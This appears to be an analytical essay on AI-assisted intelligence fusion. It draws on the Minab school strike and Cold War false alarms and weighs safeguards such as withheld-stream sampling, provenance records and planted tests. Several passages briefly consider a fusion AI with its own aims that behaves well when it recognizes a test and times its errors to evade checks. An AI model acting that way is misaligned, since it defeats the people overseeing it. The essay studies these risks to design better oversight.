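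Agencies have also begun to publish intelligence that no analyst wrote. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the agency was sending commanders AI-generated reports on a standard template, with no human involvement. Readers can learn from a label how such a report was made, but to judge whether two of them corroborate each other, they would also need to know whether the same model and images produced both.

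### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Estimates of the death toll include 157 (a United Nations mission) and more than 170 (Klare's article). Most of the dead were children. No one has suggested that Iran tricked the United States into attacking the school. The known causes involve outdated information and the people and software that relied on it.

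The building had once been part of a naval compound, and the American target database still listed it as military. A Chinese summary of American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), says commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that analysts could not update all their information before the strikes began. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times.

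Accounts differ on how much Maven contributed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published in March, blames people for leaving the record out of date. The later reporting summarized by 凤凰网 says Pentagon investigators also found too much reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

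EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site and retired General David Petraeus's belief that a person made the final decision. These claims and Semafor's account could all be true, because a person may have approved a recommendation that Maven based on a record people had neglected. The Associated Press (2026) found in July that there was still no final official accounting, and the Pentagon's inquiry remained unpublished in October.

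If the staff did rely on Maven to detect outdated records, the strike's two checks both depended on the same database entry. Maven started from that entry, so a reviewer who consulted it would have found that it agreed with Maven. Semafor notes that reviewers had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. Haun's bombing of an empty barn in Kosovo was a similar mistake, since every sign there had also once been accurate.

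Keeping the systems separate made things worse at Minab, because the correct information was in one that nobody compared with the database.

### A deceiver and a faulty system

To a commander, a subtly wrong fusion system looks much like a deceiver, because both can make several sources agree on a plausible falsehood. The methods for finding them also overlap. A map of the system's known errors, like Whaley's map of recognized decoys, could show which region or type of equipment the system handles badly.

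The comparison fails because the false information enters at a different point in each case. A deceiver has to reach each channel from outside, and usually needs a new forgery for each. A fault in the fusion system acts after collection, so a single fault can alter the reports from every channel. Britain could not stop Rommel from noticing where Allied fighters were most aggressive, but a fusion system that handled his pilots' reports could have given them a low priority, and he might never have seen the pattern.

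A fusion system may also determine where the sensors look next. If it underrates activity in one valley, it may send fewer drones there. The drones then find less, and the lack of reports seems to confirm the low rating. A deceiver can encourage this mistake, but the victim's own staff still has to choose where to look.

Other differences make a faulty system easier to deal with than a deceiver. Engineers can rerun a program on old data with one report altered and compare the results, which an army cannot do with an agent like Garbo. A deceiver can also save false reports for the most important day, but a program that misreads a type of vehicle by accident will probably do so in routine reports as well, where staff can find the error by sampling.

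This advantage disappears if the fault is deliberate. A saboteur could make the program err only when it receives a particular combination of reports, and an AI system with aims of its own might behave well whenever it recognized a test. Such a system could time its errors as a deceiver would, and as the fusion program it would also have access to every stream.

### Loud errors and quiet ones

The false attacks of 1979 and 1980 were easy to expose because they were so large. A display of hundreds of missiles conflicts with every working sensor, and officers will check it at once because the consequences would be enormous. Officers' reactions also depended on realism; Forden writes that many took the random numbers of 1980 less seriously than the recognizable attack pattern of 1979.

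A small, steady error in a fusion system may never clearly conflict with another source. Suppose the system always understates the enemy force in one sector by 2 battalions out of 20. Ordinary counting errors make an independent estimate differ from the system's by about 3 battalions, so one comparison will probably look normal. At the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting the bias would require about 18 comparisons, or about 280 if the bias were half a battalion. If the system showed no battalions at all, one comparison would be enough to detect the error.

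A false report of an attack prompts telephone calls, but nobody has a reason to call when a program leaves out a real threat. The published record therefore contains many more false alarms than omissions, and it cannot show which error is more common. The error at Minab became known because the strike killed many people. If an equally old record had led to a strike on an empty warehouse, the strike might have been counted as a success.

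Reliable systems can also make people less alert to errors. Podvig thinks Soviet operators dismissed false alarms partly because they knew their equipment was poor. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centers an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. Staff who have seen a fusion program make hundreds of correct identifications have much less reason to question the next one.

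The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) observes that people have to recognize, or at least anticipate, a source of systematic uncertainty before they can study it and correct for it.

### Checking against a withheld stream

One way to find systematic errors in a fusion system is to withhold one stream of reports and compare the system's conclusions with those reports. An army might, for example, give the system satellite images, intercepts and radar but hold back reports from a few ground patrols.

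Suppose the fused picture is wrong on 2% of items, and that analysts check a random sample against a withheld stream that always reveals the truth. The chance that n items are all correct is 0.98 multiplied by itself n times. This first falls below 5% when n is 149, so the analysts must check 149 items for a 95% chance of meeting at least one error. The number changes a great deal with the circumstances:

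| Situation | Items to check for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|
| 2% of items are wrong and the check never misses | 149 |
| 2% are wrong and the check catches four errors in five | 186 |
| 0.2% are wrong and the check never misses | 1,497 |
| 2% are wrong, but all the errors are in one-tenth of the items, and analysts check only those | 14 |

The last row shows the value of a good guess about where the system is weak. A service that suspects that its program misreads one region should sample that region heavily but still check some items at random in case it is wrong.

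Real patrols also make mistakes. If they are wrong 5% of the time, the patrols and the fusion system will disagree on about ten items in a sample of 149, three because the system is wrong and seven because the patrols are. If each disagreement takes half a day to investigate, all ten will take one analyst a week. An analyst who keeps finding that the patrol was wrong may stop looking carefully.

Sampling is much better at testing a system than at catching every wrong target. If 2% of a list of 1,000 targets were wrong, checking a sample of 149 would find about three of the 20 errors and leave 17. If the school at Minab had been on such a list, it would have had a 15% chance of being in the sample. To catch every error, staff would have to look at a recent picture of each target, which they may not have time to do on the first day of a war.

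Withholding a stream also makes the fused picture worse. If three independent sensors each have a typical error of 2 kilometers, combining all three gives a typical error of 1.15 kilometers, and combining two gives 1.41. The system may also miss a connection between the withheld reports and the rest, as the staff at 12th Army Group did before the Bodenplatte attack. Analysts can recover most of this loss by comparing the withheld reports with the fused picture and then adding them to it a few hours later. That delay is usually acceptable for an estimate of an army's strength, but not for missile warning.

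The choice of where to collect the withheld stream must not depend on the fusion system's output. If patrols go only to places the system has marked as important, they will never find the camp it failed to mark. A patrol can count tanks, but it cannot tell whether the system's assessment of a general's intentions is wrong. If the same decoy fools both the patrol and the system's sensors, the patrol's report will wrongly confirm the system's.

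### Other safeguards and their costs

Recording a first reading of each stream before the streams are merged would have preserved the American lieutenant's map in 1944. It also catches a fusion system that discards or distorts a report, because the original reading is still there to compare. It does not catch a sensor the enemy has deceived or an assumption that all the readers share. A radar operator may need a few minutes to record a reading, and a translator with a stack of intercepts may need much longer. The merge can still find connections afterwards if the recording does not delay it too much.

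**Provenance records** can reveal that three reports came from one agent, or that nobody has looked at a building for ten years. American intelligence agencies already require analysts to cite sources in finished assessments, under directive ICD 206. At Minab, a date beside the database entry could have shown a reviewer that the entry was old. It would not have led the reviewer to the analyst's 2019 note, because the database had no link to the note.

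A separate program should write these records as reports arrive, because a fault in the fusion system could otherwise affect both its assessment and the explanation of it. NORAD followed a similar principle after June 1980, when its new software checked outgoing messages against the data that had gone in. The main drawbacks are the risk to secrecy, since a detailed record can expose an agent, and the time people must spend reading the records to find errors.

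People exposed the three false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 by checking the raw sensor reports. Such checks are the best safeguard against processing errors, and they take only minutes when someone already suspects an error. They do much less against a decoy, which looks just as real in the raw data.

Access to raw data also requires people who can read it, and fusion programs are attractive partly because they need fewer such people. Semafor says Maven condenses hours or days of work into minutes. A staff reduced to match would have little time to repeat that work by hand. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a fictional warning operator whose new machine-learning tools have made the raw data inaccessible. The operator has less than two minutes to evaluate an alarm and cannot do what Petrov did. Designers could easily create this situation by removing old displays that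 they consider clutter.

Testers can plant invented reports in a fusion system and compare its assessment with the one they know is correct. For example, they might report vehicle movements in a region where they suspect the system is biased. This finds errors in areas that no withheld stream covers. It misses errors the testers did not think of, and it does not catch a system that behaves differently when it detects a test.

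Test data can also be mistaken for real data, as it was in November 1979. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more cases on consecutive days the following March. On March 5 a radar site's computer processed a simulated target as real. On March 6 someone at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch wrongly, and the station sent out test data as real. The memos differ on whether the operator made the mistake or had received a wrong order. A general was monitoring each test, and staff recognized both errors quickly. Everyone involved in the second test had also had 72 hours' notice.

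Advance notice makes a test safer but less realistic, because people who know about it will be unusually alert. A separate test center avoids the danger of testing on the live system, but it tests a copy, which may not contain the live machine's faults, such as NORAD's faulty chip.

If one model reads the intercepts and another reads the images, a fault in one affects only that stream and may appear as a contradiction between streams, which analysts can investigate. After the alarm of June 6, 1980, NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, which could not have had quite the same fault. The protection is weaker for language models, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. All the streams also share the final step, where the models' results are combined. A simple program or a small group of people would be easier to check there than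 another large model.

Different systems also disagree for harmless reasons. GAO complained in 1985 that NORAD's computers and those at other command posts did not process data identically, so two correct displays could look inconsistent during an attack. But standard equipment causes problems too. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs ordered NORAD to use the same type of computer as other commands, but that computer had too little capacity for missile warning, and adapting its software added nearly $3 million a year in costs.

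These costs fall in different places, so a service short of time might choose differently from one short of staff:

| Safeguard | Time | Staff | False alarms | Missed connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First readings before merging | Minutes to hours per report | A reader or program for each stream | Few | Some, until the merge |
| Provenance records | Little to write, more to read | Few, if software keeps them | Few | None |
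| Access to raw reports | Minutes per check | Specialists in each kind of data | Some, from misreadings | None |
| One withheld stream | Hours or days per disagreement | Analysts to investigate | Many, if the stream is unreliable | Many, unless it is merged later |
| Planted test cases | Little during operations | People to write realistic cases | Rare, but serious if test data escapes | None |
| Different models | Some, to compare results | Engineers for each model | Many, from harmless differences | Some, if no later step compares the streams |

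It is reasonable to adopt provenance records and access to raw reports first, because they interfere least with fusion. But both help only once someone becomes suspicious, and a subtle error gives people little reason to be. Random checks against a data stream withheld from the fusion system don't depend on suspicion. If the system might have been sabotaged, or might have aims of its own, the service should also change which stream it withholds from time to time and keep that choice out of any file the system can read.
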